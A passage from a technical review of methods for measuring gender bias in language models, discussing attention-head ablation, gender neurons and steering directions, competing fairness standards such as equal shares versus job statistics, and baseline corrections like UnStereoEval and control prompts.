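Sivakumar and colleagues did a simpler analysis of Mistral 7B, which has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers. They recorded how often each head gave its highest attention score to a particular pairing of occupation and pronoun in WinoBias, such as "doctor" and "her". The largest differences between correct and incorrect pairings were in layers 0 and 8.

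They then replaced the outputs of the most biased heads with their average values, so that these heads no longer responded to the sentence. The baseline figures match those of the instruction-tuned Mistral:

| Heads replaced | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical | Selection bias, ambiguous | Selection bias, unambiguous | Aggregate selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.61% | 45.72% | 22.40% | 34.06% |
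| 1 | 79.29% | 44.70% | 18.25% | 31.46% |
| 5 | 84.85% | 42.78% | 13.05% | 27.83% |
| 10 | 84.09% | 41.54% | 12.66% | 26.95% |
| 20 | 78.91% | 44.78% | 17.19% | 30.97% |

Replacing ten heads reduced selection bias by 43% on unambiguous sentences, mainly because Mistral followed the grammar more often when it contradicted the stereotype. On ambiguous sentences, where grammar could not settle the answer, bias fell by only 9%. Replacing 20 heads undid more than half of the improvement, so replacing more heads does not always remove more bias. Sivakumar and colleagues give no results for randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of the change is specific to these ten.

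### Neurons in Llama

Yu and Ananiadou traced gender through individual neurons in the original Llama 7B, a base model. They define a neuron as a unit in an attention or feed-forward layer that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by a coefficient that depends on the text. Converting this vector into token scores shows which words the neuron makes more or less probable.

One neuron in layer 18 promotes words such as "himself" and "gentleman" when its coefficient is positive, and "herself" and "actress" when it is negative. The coefficient was 0.38 after "The guard is a" and −0.41 after "The nurse is a". The coefficients of feed-forward neurons in layers 11 and 14 changed sign in the same way. From these two sentences alone, Yu and Ananiadou conclude that the occupation activates gender neurons in lower layers, and that attention passes the information to the last position, where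 it activates neurons in higher layers.

The search also found neurons in the first layers that had little to do with gender. Disabling two of them cut Llama's arithmetic accuracy from 51.9% to 7.5%. A component can therefore have a large effect on a gender test just because the model relies on it for almost everything.

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) found a milder form of this overlap in Llama 2. Disrupting the 3,000 connections between components that contributed most to bias lowered gender bias by 25% to 29%, but it also lowered performance at judging whether sentences are grammatical by 6% to 7%. The set of important connections changed noticeably after further training on Shakespeare, which was unrelated to the test sentences. A map of where gender is represented in one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a fine-tuned version.

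### A gender direction in Llama and Mistral

Other researchers look for a direction in the hidden states instead of individual components. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, did this for eight chat and instruction-tuned models. They asked each model which gender a sentence describes and subtracted the probability of male words from that of female words. They called the result the disparity score. The method then has four steps:

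1. Sort the sentences into female-leaning, male-leaning and neutral, with neutral meaning a score between −0.05 and 0.05.
2. Subtract the average hidden state of the neutral sentences from those of the other two groups.
3. Average each group, giving more weight to sentences with stronger scores, and scale the two averages to the same length. The gender vector is the female average minus the male one.
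4. Measure how far the hidden state of a new sentence extends along this vector. This is its projection.

The researchers compared the projections with the disparity scores, then subtracted each projection from the hidden states to see whether the disparity would disappear. Changing hidden states in this way is called activation steering. Typical disparity here is the root mean square of the scores, so opposite signs do not cancel:

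| Model | Correlation of projection and disparity | Typical disparity before steering | Typical disparity after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The steering results are good evidence that the models use this direction when they name a gender. The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because Cyberey and colleagues built the vectors from the disparity scores of similar sentences. They also call the typical disparity "bias", which is too broad a term. Many of the sentences contain explicitly gendered words, and a model that answers "female" to a sentence about a woman is correct. Reducing the disparity to zero would remove correct information along with stereotypes.

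Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that give a finer breakdown of a hidden state. They learn to rewrite it as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands, in the hope that each feature has one clear meaning. But they can miss information that the model spreads over many features. In a study of credit decisions, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that steering along a direction for race changed a model's decisions, but found no race-related features with sparse autoencoders. The same could happen with gender, so failing to find a gender feature is weak evidence that a model does not use gender.

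### Agreement with probability measures

Cyberey and colleagues also ran a more independent comparison on one model, Qwen 1.8B, by applying the gender vector from their original sentences to a pronoun test based on Winogender. The projections had a correlation of 0.82 with the difference between the probabilities of female and male pronouns, so the two measures ranked the sentences similarly. But most sentences had a positive projection, indicating a female lean, even when the model favored a male pronoun. A projection of zero therefore did not correspond to equal pronoun probabilities.

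Van der Wal and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between the gender scores of occupations in their model's word embeddings and in a sentence-similarity task. Both scores come from internal vectors, so the correlation is not evidence that either score agrees with the model's output probabilities. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that WEAT results matched the behavior of chat models in recruitment, but those results came from separate embedding models.

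Internal measures could reveal a bias that a particular output test misses. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such a bias in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They found a direction that separates statements by experts from statements by beginners. Steering Llama 3 8B away from expertise cut the share of job applicants it would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%, so the direction can affect decisions. They then added "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man" to professional questions. They report that gender affected the model's position along this direction but had little effect on the reading level of its answers. The evidence for a gender effect is weak, though, because they state in the caption to their main results that they found no significant gender differences.

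If such a hidden difference exists, it could lead to unequal treatment in an untested setting, and a pronoun test would not reveal the risk. An internal measure can also falsely suggest that a model will treat people unequally. In *It's How You Ask*, for example, the model represented the gender of names, but its outputs did not depend on it.

Stereotyping, such as describing women as warm and men as leaders, is easier to see in the model's word probabilities than in a vector built from "he" and "she", which may miss it. A single line from male to female also leaves out non-binary people. When Vig and colleagues repeated their neuron experiment with "person" and "they", they found the effects spread much more evenly across the layers of GPT-2. They concluded that the model had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

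## Equal shares, job statistics or training text as the standard of fairness

All the measures described so far treat some result as unbiased, such as log-odds of zero or a StereoSet score of 50. A bias score therefore measures how far the model is from a reference distribution, which is the set of gender proportions that count as unbiased. The same model can get a different score if the reference changes.

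Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation and account for 12% of its mentions in the training text. In a sentence about someone in that occupation, a model gives "she" 10% of the probability that the two pronouns share. The gap depends on the standard:

| Standard | Women's share | Gap from the model's 10% | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points | 2.20 |
| Job statistics | 20% | 10 points | 0.81 |
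| Training text | 12% | 2 points | 0.20 |

The standard can also change which of two models looks better. A second model that gives "she" 35% is closer to equal shares than the first model, but further from both the job statistics and the training text.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, call this the missing-target problem. They asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of the population. Whether the result is a success or a failure depends on which figure the models should match, if any. Each statistic only describes a population, so using it as a target for a model requires a reason.

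### Two worldviews

Friedler and colleagues (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace disagreements about fairness to assumptions about the world. They distinguish the qualities that a decision should depend on, such as a student's potential, from the available measurements, such as exam grades. Under the worldview they call "what you see is what you get", measured differences between people almost match the differences in those qualities. Under "We're All Equal", groups have essentially the same underlying qualities, and a measured gap between them comes from a biased process. A weaker version allows that groups may differ, but holds that decisions should treat them as equal because the causes of any differences are outside people's control.

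Mackraz and colleagues explicitly adopt the "We're All Equal" worldview in their study of Llama, Falcon and Mistral. Although they observe that the models' associations mirror US job statistics, they count any skew as a bias that needs correcting. A researcher with the opposite worldview could cite the same resemblance as evidence that the models are accurate.

Both worldviews were originally about decisions that affect people, such as college admissions, and they fit pronoun predictions only loosely. "We're All Equal" implies that women's small share of plumbing jobs comes from their circumstances rather than a lack of ability, but it does not imply that half of all plumbers are women. Someone can also accept the job statistics as a correct count of plumbers without believing that they reflect ability. Anyone who wants a model to match the statistics therefore also has to argue that it should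 reproduce this count when it writes about a plumber.

The main argument for equal shares is that a statistic about a group is weak evidence about an individual. If 20% of the people in an occupation are women, a model that assumes "he" is wrong about one in five people in it. The shares of men and women in an occupation also partly reflect discrimination and unequal access to training and promotion. Zheng and colleagues argue that an evaluator who uses these shares as the target is choosing to match the outcome of those processes, and has to defend that choice.

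However, forcing equal probabilities can erase true information. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability in every context would predict real text less accurately and give a false picture to someone who wanted a realistic simulation of a workforce. Chen and colleagues cite a claim from 2023 research that most methods for reducing bias also damage useful gender information, so that models predict the wrong gender even when the prompt states the correct one.

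Supporters of equal shares can reply that a model could correctly state what proportion of plumbers are women and still not assume the gender of a plumber in a story. The damage that Chen and colleagues describe suggests that the two are hard to separate in practice, but it does not make the goal incoherent.

Zheng and colleagues make the standard depend on the model's purpose. When a model is asked to invent a character in a named country, they argue for the proportions in that country's population. They would use job statistics only for a declared purpose, such as simulating a workforce or reconstructing a historical one. Men and women each make up about half of the population, so population shares are almost the same as equal shares. The difference matters when there are more categories. With a third category for non-binary people, equal shares would give each category a third of the characters,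 while population shares would give each person the same weight. In tests on race, religion and sexual orientation, Zheng and colleagues rescored the same model outputs using equal shares instead of population shares. Individual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model.

### GPT-2 and the US workforce

*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of a causal model with job statistics. The researchers used the smallest GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generation model on Hugging Face. The model completed "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a" 7,000 times each. Other prompts added details such as ethnicity or religion, which brought the total to 396,000 completions. They matched 44 of the 50 most frequent jobs to US statistics from 2019. Because they had generated the same number of sentences for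 each group, they rescaled the results to the make-up of the real workforce.

GPT-2 ranked the jobs by women's share in much the same order as the job statistics, with a Kendall's tau of 0.628 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). But the model predicted less gender segregation than exists. Its predicted share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where women hold less than 25% of positions, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where they hold more than 75%. GPT-2 would be judged very differently against a standard of equal shares, since more than 90% of its software engineers were men.

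The same completions look worse when the question is which jobs women do, instead of who does each job:

| | GPT-2 | US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the five most common jobs for women | 41% | 17% |
| Men in the five most common jobs for men | 24% | 14% |

GPT-2 gave 14% of women the job of waitress and 11% the job of nurse, while only about 4% of employed American women are nurses. Kirk and colleagues see the main bias in how often the model gives women the same few jobs. A comparison with job statistics has to specify whether it measures, for example, the share of women among nurses or the share of nurses among women, because a model can be close to the real figure on one and far from it on the other.

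Kirk and colleagues conclude that models should not make occupational segregation worse, but leave open whether they should reflect it or correct it.

### Human perceptions as another reference

People's beliefs about an occupation can differ from its statistics, so some researchers use both. Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, compared five OpenAI chat models with three references: ratings of occupations from a 2003 psychology study, US job statistics from 2023, and a 50% benchmark. The models read sentences such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets" and had to answer "male" or "female". Bas took the probabilities of the two answers and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from each reference:

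KL divergence = the sum over both genders of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

Here P is the model's probability for a gender and Q is the reference's. A value of zero means they match. All five models were closer to the job statistics than to human perceptions, and all were far from equal shares (50%). GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to the job statistics, while GPT-4o was closest to human perceptions and to equal shares.

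A model can be closest to the job statistics without reproducing them. If an occupation is 80% male and a model answers "male" with complete certainty, its divergence from the statistics is ln(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.22, and its divergence from equal shares is ln(1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.69. A model that always picked the majority gender would therefore look realistic on this measure, even though it exaggerated every imbalance. In the comparison with human perceptions, the ratings cover 404 occupations and the statistics cover 316, so some of the difference between the two scores may come from the different lists. Bas also had to convert ratings on a seven-point scale into probabilities, but a person who rates a job as fairly male has not estimated how many men do it.

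*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compared stories written by language models with the same two kinds of reference. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, while men did so in only five. Next-word tests often lean toward men instead, so results can differ between tasks even when the reference is fixed.

### Training text as a third standard

Comparing a model with its training text shows whether the model learned an imbalance from the text or added to it, which helps a developer decide whether to change the data or the training method. The comparison is much weaker as a standard of fairness, because a model that perfectly copied a sexist text would score zero for bias. It also requires access to the training text, which most developers do not provide.

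Job statistics are a poor substitute for the training text, for several reasons:

- Official statistics count each worker once, while a famous person may appear in thousands of documents. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia biographies are about women.
- Writers often choose exceptional cases. Kirk and colleagues suggest that articles about male nurses or female plumbers may explain why GPT-2 predicted less segregation than exists.
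- Text mentions men's jobs more often. In OntoNotes, a dataset that includes news and web text, mentions of men were more than twice as likely to contain a job title as mentions of women.
- The statistics usually cover one country in one year and leave out informal work. Training text comes from many countries and periods.
- Job titles and official categories do not match exactly. Gadhia and colleagues had to compare "scientist" with a category for all life, physical and social science occupations.

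### OLMo and the Dolma corpus

OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its developers published the training text. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, used this to compare OLMo 7B with Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens from which its training text came. Their method had four steps:

1. Take a sample of 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations, and find sentences that contain both the occupation and gendered words such as "she" or "uncle".
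2. Give the base model 23 sentence openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and generate 50 completions for each opening under each of four sampling settings.
3. Count a text as male or female only if all its gendered words belong to one gender.
4. Compare women's share in the completions with their share in Dolma.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in Dolma, and women's share was generally lower than in US job statistics. Thaler and colleagues also calculated a stereotype score, the average distance from equal shares. By its formula, a split of 75% to 25% scores 0.25. They repeated the test on two tuned versions of the model, one trained on instructions (SFT) and one trained further on data that marks some responses as better than others (Instruct):

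| | Stereotype score | Average change in women's share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma text | 0.25 | – |
| OLMo 7B, base | 0.35 | −8.52 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.53 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.12 points |

The Instruct version has the same stereotype score as the training text, but women were the majority in most of the Instruct version's occupations. The score does not show whether there are too many men or too many women.

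Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplifies the bias in its data. This could mean that each occupation's association with a gender became stronger, or that the model wrote about men more often overall. The results for groups of occupations fit the second explanation better. Women's share fell in every group except cleaning. Personal care jobs, such as hairdresser and nanny, leaned female in Dolma, yet women's share of them fell by 5.63 points, which brought them closer to an even split. If the model had strengthened every association, women's share of these jobs would have risen. In the many occupations that already leaned male, either explanation would lower women's share.

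The size of the change is also uncertain. A sentence such as "The nurse helped him" counts as male whatever the nurse's gender. The researchers' sentence openings are not a typical sample of how Dolma mentions occupations, so a model that had learned the text perfectly could still produce shares that differ from Dolma's. The base models completed sentence openings, while the tuned models responded to requests to describe a person, so some of the rise in women's share may come from the change in prompts.

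In stories by the base model OLMo 3, women's share was above the job statistics for nearly all occupations, whereas in those by the original OLMo 7B it was below them. The two studies used different prompts, so the models may not explain the whole difference. Gadhia and colleagues also followed 15 of the occupations through three stages of further training. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after training on instructions, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters were women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise women's share to 76%.

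Gadhia and colleagues could not explain the rise from the instruction data. Female words were 7.7% more common than male words in that data, but mentions of the selected occupations mostly leaned male. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, so the overall level changed much more than the order of the occupations. The researchers treat the job statistics only as a reference point and do not suggest that models should match them.

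### Probabilities and most likely outputs

A model can meet a standard in its probabilities and fail it in its outputs. Suppose an occupation is 60% male and the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40%, which matches the job statistics exactly. If a program samples from these probabilities to write 100 stories about someone in that occupation, about 60 will have a male character. If it always picks the most probable word, all 100 will. A model that gave "he" 50.1% and "she" 49.9% would almost exactly meet the standard of equal shares, but picking the most probable word would still produce "he" every time.

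Many programs use a setting between these two, called temperature. It divides the model's raw scores before softmax, so a temperature below 1 increases the log-odds and makes likely words more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a 20% share for "she" falls to 12%. If the original 20% matched the job statistics, a researcher would find an 8-point gap in the generated text that was absent from the original probabilities. One of the four settings in the OLMo study used this temperature, and two others excluded unlikely words. Thaler and colleagues found that the choice of setting had little practical effect on their results.

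Always choosing the most likely pronoun can seem more accurate than sampling pronouns in proportion to job statistics. In an occupation that is 60% male, a model that always writes "he" is right for 60% of people, while one that writes "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40% of the time is right for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Two people could therefore both want a model that matches the world and still disagree about which to use. Someone who wants the best guess about each person would prefer the model that never mentions a woman, while someone who wants a realistic set of characters would not.

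Generated text often shows this concentration. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined thousands of fictional profiles for 41 occupations. In the median occupation, every profile from Mistral and DeepSeek had the same gender. The study measured variety with entropy, which is zero when all the profiles have one gender and highest for an even split. Average entropy ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.30 for GPT-4, compared with 0.66 for the US workforce. However, in 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation, most profiles had the gender that is the minority in the actual workforce. For example, 85% of Gemini's software developers were women, compared with 20% of real ones.

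*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) scored models against both job statistics and equal shares. The models matched neither, but they were closer to the job statistics and tended to exaggerate the imbalances in them. Direct preference optimization, a common method of training on preferences, failed badly at producing a chosen distribution because it trains a model to converge on one best response, while a distribution requires several. Concentration in generated text can therefore come from later training as well as sampling settings, so it is not a reliable guide to the base model's probabilities.

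It is natural to measure intrinsic bias by comparing the model's probabilities with a reference, because those probabilities do not depend on the sampling method. Readers see only the outputs, so a claim about what they will encounter must also specify the sampling method.

### Ranking models without an ideal

Chen and colleagues deliberately leave the ideal open in OccuGender, their occupation benchmark. They say that someone who wants no bias between men and women could aim for equal probabilities, while someone who wants a model to assume no gender could prefer neutral words such as "they". The published shares can still be set against different standards. The table does this for the five base models under direct questions, using the average of two distances, one for female-dominated jobs and one for male-dominated jobs. The real shares are 89.2% women and 94.4% men:

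| Base model | Female share, female-dominated jobs | Male share, male-dominated jobs | Distance from equal shares | Distance from job statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 73.5% | 13.8 points | 28.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4% | 84.4% | 19.4 points | 22.4 points |
| Gemma 7B | 72.4% | 91.2% | 31.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | 83.3% | 97.1% | 40.2 points | 4.3 points |
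| Gemma 2 9B | 86.9% | 98.9% | 42.9 points | 3.4 points |

The two standards rank the models in exactly opposite orders. Llama 2 is the least biased model by equal shares and the most biased by the job statistics. Prompts that ask for an anecdote give slightly different rankings, but the two standards' rankings are again opposite. Under direct questions, all five models assigned neutral words less than 1.5% of the probability, so neutral words do not help to choose between the models.

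The reversal occurs because most of the models' shares are between 50% and the real figure, so moving away from equal shares brings them closer to the job statistics. If every model exaggerated the real imbalance, the two standards would give the same result, because the model closest to the statistics would also be the closest to 50%.

A score that doesn't define an ideal can rank models by how strongly they associate jobs with gender. Gemma 2 has stronger associations than Llama 2 on this scale, whichever standard of fairness a reader prefers. Calling Gemma 2 more biased requires choosing a standard, unless all the models fall on the same side of every standard being considered.

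## Neutral sentences and control prompts as baselines

Equal shares, job statistics and training text are all standards from outside the model. Some researchers instead compare the model with itself, using text in which gender should not matter. They can count any clear preference for "he" or "she" in this neutral text as bias. Alternatively, they can use it as a baseline and subtract it from the preference in stereotyped text, which removes any general preference for "he" from the result.

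### Sentences without gendered words

*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) introduces UnStereoEval, a method for testing whether models favor one gender when nothing else in the sentence suggests it. Each test item is a minimal pair, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". Both versions have to read naturally, and no other word in them should be strongly linked to one pronoun in the training text.

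To score the words, the researchers used the Pile, a large public collection of text that several of the tested models learned from. They counted how often each word appears in the same ten-word stretch as "he" or "she". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares such a count with what chance would produce:

PMI(word, she) = log( P(word and "she" together) ÷ (P(word) × P("she")) )

PMI is zero when the two words occur together exactly as often as their separate frequencies predict. The gender score of a word, written δ, is the difference between its PMI with each pronoun:

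δ(word) = PMI(word, she) − PMI(word, he)

A positive score means a stronger link to "she". "Livable" and "dormitory" are linked slightly more to "she", while "motivational" and "decision" are linked slightly more to "he". A sentence gets the score of its most gendered word, and the filter keeps the sentence only if that score is within a set range, such as -0.65 to 0.65.

The filter removes most of the older pronoun benchmarks. At a limit of 0.65, only 409 of 1,586 WinoBias pairs and 107 of 240 Winogender pairs remain. Belem and colleagues therefore produced new sentences:

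1. Choose 500 seed words with scores close to zero.
2. Ask ChatGPT for gender-neutral sentences that contain a seed word and "he", then repeat the request with "she". The sentences can have up to 5, 10 or 20 words, which gives three datasets called USE-5, USE-10 and USE-20.
3. Swap the pronouns to turn each sentence into a pair.
4. Ask ChatGPT whether each version is a likely sentence, and discard the pair if either is not.
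5. Apply the word filter.

Each dataset has more than 4,400 pairs before the last step. Six computer science researchers checked 100 items from each and judged 97% of them neutral on average.

But the word filter can miss gendered sentences. It scores only words that occur near both pronouns, about 46% of the English vocabulary that the researchers extracted from the Pile. A sentence about someone called Brad passed even a strict limit of 0.5, and only ChatGPT's check removed it. Weak associations can also add up. If a sentence has five words that each score 0.2 and contribute independently, the total is 1.0, which multiplies the odds of "she" by 2.7 if the scores use natural logarithms. The sentence would still pass the 0.5 limit because the filter checks each word separately.

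### Results for 28 models

UnStereoEval counts a pair as neutral if neither version is more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. In natural logarithms:

|log P(female version) − log P(male version)| ≤ ln 1.65 ≈ 0.50

The fairness score is the percentage of neutral pairs, so 100% is ideal. The preference disparity is the percentage of pairs in which the model clearly prefers "she" minus the percentage in which it clearly prefers "he". (The project page for *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* uses a different scale, on which 50% means no disparity.)

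Belem and colleagues tested 28 models, seven of which were versions of Pythia trained on text without duplicates. On the generated sentences, the fairness scores ranged from 9% to 41%. The range was wider on the filtered versions of WinoBias and Winogender, from 3% to 44%. The table splits the pairs into three groups, calculated from the published fairness scores and preference disparities at a limit of 0.65:

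| Model | USE-5: neutral | USE-5: prefers "she" | USE-5: prefers "he" | WinoBias: neutral | WinoBias: prefers "she" | WinoBias: prefers "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23% | 28% | 49% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19% | 27% | 54% | 17% | 7% | 76% |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% | 18% | 44% | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 17% | 53% | 22% | 6% | 73% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21% | 14% | 65% | 21% | 7% | 73% |
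| Pythia 12B | 32% | 44% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| OLMo 7B | 17% | 64% | 18% | 16% | 6% | 78% |

Belem and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size across six model families. Mixtral 8x7B scored lower than the smaller Mistral 7B on all five datasets, but of the three Llama 2 models, the largest scored best on USE-5 and worst on WinoBias. Among the original Pythia models, the smallest scored 21% on USE-5, the second largest 12% and the largest 32%. Stereotyping grew with model size in EuroGEST, but EuroGEST compares stereotypes with one another, whereas a general preference for "he" is enough to lower the UnStereoEval score.

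Tightening the word filter from no limit to 0.65 changed the USE-5 scores only slightly, by at most 1.33 percentage points. On WinoBias, all 28 models leaned further toward "he" after filtering. Mistral 7B's preference disparity, for example, went from −54 to −67. Belem and colleagues conclude that gender bias does not come only from gendered words, and that its source needs more research.

### The missing base rate

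The researchers expected a model to give both versions of a sentence about the same probability once the gendered words were gone. This does not follow from the way they scored the words. In the formula for δ, the word's own frequency cancels, and dividing by the frequency of each pronoun leaves:

δ(word) = log( P(word | she) ÷ P(word | he) )

Here P(word | she) is the chance of finding the word near any given "she", so the score doesn't depend on how common each pronoun is. Suppose a collection of text contains "he" 1,800 times and "she" 1,000 times, and "vacation" appears near 18 uses of "he" and 10 uses of "she". That is 1% in both cases, so "vacation" has a score of zero, even though a pronoun near "vacation" is 1.8 times as likely to be "he" as "she".

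Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

log( P(she | word) ÷ P(he | word) ) = δ(word) + log( P(she) ÷ P(he) )

The word filter does not change the last term, which is the base rate. With the pronouns in this example, this term is ln(1 ÷ 1.8) = −0.59, which is outside the tolerance of 0.50. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly, and associated no word with either gender, would prefer "he" in every pair, giving it a fairness score of 0% and a preference disparity of −100.

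A ratio of 1.8 is realistic. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that, among the model's English training documents with a personal pronoun such as "he", "she" or "they", 50.73% contain a form of "he" and 28.45% contain a form of "she", a ratio of 1.78. *ROBBIE* (2023) found that the ratio is generally above 1 in public training datasets and reaches 3.78 in text from HackerNews, a technology news site. It also cites shares of 30% and 14% for the training text of Google's PaLM, a ratio of 2.1. All these figures count a document once however often it uses a pronoun, so the ratio for individual words could be higher or lower. For the Pile, there is only a rougher indication. About 66% of its words occur at least once near "he" and 44% near "she", though Belem and colleagues note that "he" is also a Spanish verb form.

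The base rate would explain why the filter hardly helped, since removing gendered words cannot change the base rate. It may also explain why filtering strengthened the preference for "he" on WinoBias. The filter removes sentences with strongly female occupations, which would otherwise pull the model toward "she" and partly hide its default preference for "he".

A model's general preference for one pronoun also affects how to interpret its results on individual sentences. Of the 28 models, 22 preferred "We appreciate that he's here" over the same sentence with "she". *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (AIhub, 2024), a plain-language account of the study, warns that such a preference could promote the view that men's company is more valued. But a model that generally prefers "he" would probably also prefer "We regret that he's here". Only a stronger preference for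 "he" in the first sentence than in the second would show that the model connects men with being appreciated.

The base rate cannot fully explain the models' pronoun preferences, however. On USE-5, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B preferred "she", though both strongly preferred "he" on WinoBias. The difference between two other Pythia models is even harder to explain, because both were trained on the same text, with the same pronoun frequencies. On USE-5, Pythia 1.4B had a preference disparity of −61, while Pythia 2.8B had +52.

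The pronoun's position may partly explain why the Pythia models disagree. In USE-5, the pronoun is typically the first word, while in WinoBias about nine words come before it. A causal model has to predict an opening "He" or "She" with no context, so it gives each word the same probability in every pair that begins this way. If one model favors "She" as an opening word, thousands of pairs shift toward "she" together. Belem and colleagues found no obvious patterns in the sentences, but they did not report testing this explanation. A simple test would be to leave out the first word's probability and see whether the models still disagree.

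### Subtracting a control prompt

A control prompt deals with the general preference directly. The researcher measures the log-odds of female over male words after a stereotyped prompt, measures them again after a similar prompt without the stereotyped content, and subtracts:

shift = log-odds after the concept prompt − log-odds after the control prompt

Suppose that after "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store", a model gives "She" a probability of 0.02 and "He" 0.03. The log-odds are −0.41, which looks like a male lean. After the control, "Someone shopped at some store", the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, so the log-odds are −1.61. The shift is −0.41 + 1.61 = +1.20. The cosmetics store made "She" 3.3 times as likely relative to "He", even though "He" remained the more probable word. (These probabilities are invented.)

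*Guilt by Association*, by Chen, West and Gonen, uses this method to test 124 gendered concepts. The concepts cover shops, activities, occupations, sports, academic subjects and life priorities such as marriage or salary. Half of the conditions are direct, meaning the person uses or does the thing, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". The others are indirect, meaning the thing is only present, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The control for the indirect prompt is "Someone was walking down the street".

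The table gives the average shift toward the stereotyped gender, with the sign reversed for male concepts so that the two kinds do not cancel:

| Base model | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.45 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the odds of the stereotyped gender rise by a factor of about 2.5 when the person engages with a concept and about 2.1 when the concept is only nearby. For Mistral 7B, the factors are 2.3 and 2.2. The average shift across the four models was in the stereotypical direction for 111 of the 124 concepts in the direct condition and 119 in the indirect one.

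The direct results could reflect a reasonable guess, since most customers of cosmetics stores are women. Walking past one is much weaker evidence about a person, so the indirect results are harder to explain that way. Some of the indirect prompts are ambiguous, however. One template for occupations is "Someone mentioned a friend working as" followed by the job. If the job is nurse, the next word "She" could easily refer to the friend, and the shift would then reflect an ordinary stereotype about nurses. This affects only part of the dataset, because the prompts about shops and most of the other groups mention nobody else.

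Chen, West and Gonen read these probabilities only from base models because instruction-tuned models assign almost no probability to the gendered words at that point. To test tuned models, they asked for the person's likely gender and classified the answers. Across the nine models in that test, female concepts in the indirect condition raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%.

The controls are not perfect either. "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" differs from "Someone was walking down the street" in its gender associations, but also in naming a specific place. The researchers checked the effect of such differences with 21 neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop. With perfect controls, these concepts would produce no shift, but in the indirect condition they moved the log-odds toward female words by 0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Mistral 7B.

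This error hardly affects the averages in the table, since it increases the shift for female concepts and reduces the shift for male ones by about the same amount. But it does distort comparisons between the two, so a conclusion about which is stronger can depend on the control. In the indirect condition, Mistral's shift was +1.02 for female concepts and −0.55 for male ones, which suggests that its female associations are nearly twice as strong. Subtracting the 0.23 measured with neutral concepts gives +0.79 and −0.78, which are almost equal in size. The correction is approximate because there are few neutral concepts and none for life priorities.

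### Dividing by a prior probability

The same idea appeared earlier in research on masked models. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, wanted to know how strongly BERT associates a word such as "programmer" with men. They first hid the pronoun in "he is a programmer" and recorded the probability that BERT gave to "he". They then hid "programmer" as well, which left "___ is a ___", and recorded the probability of "he" again. This second figure is the prior, the probability of "he" from the sentence structure alone. Their score for each pronoun is:

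log( P(he | programmer) ÷ P(he | both words hidden) )

The bias is the score for "he" minus the score for "she". Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.20 when a blank replaces "programmer", and 0.50 and 0.10 when the word is present. The odds of "he" over "she" rise from 2 to 5, so the bias is ln(5 ÷ 2) = 0.92. This equals the difference in log-odds between the original prompt and a control prompt with a blank in place of "programmer".

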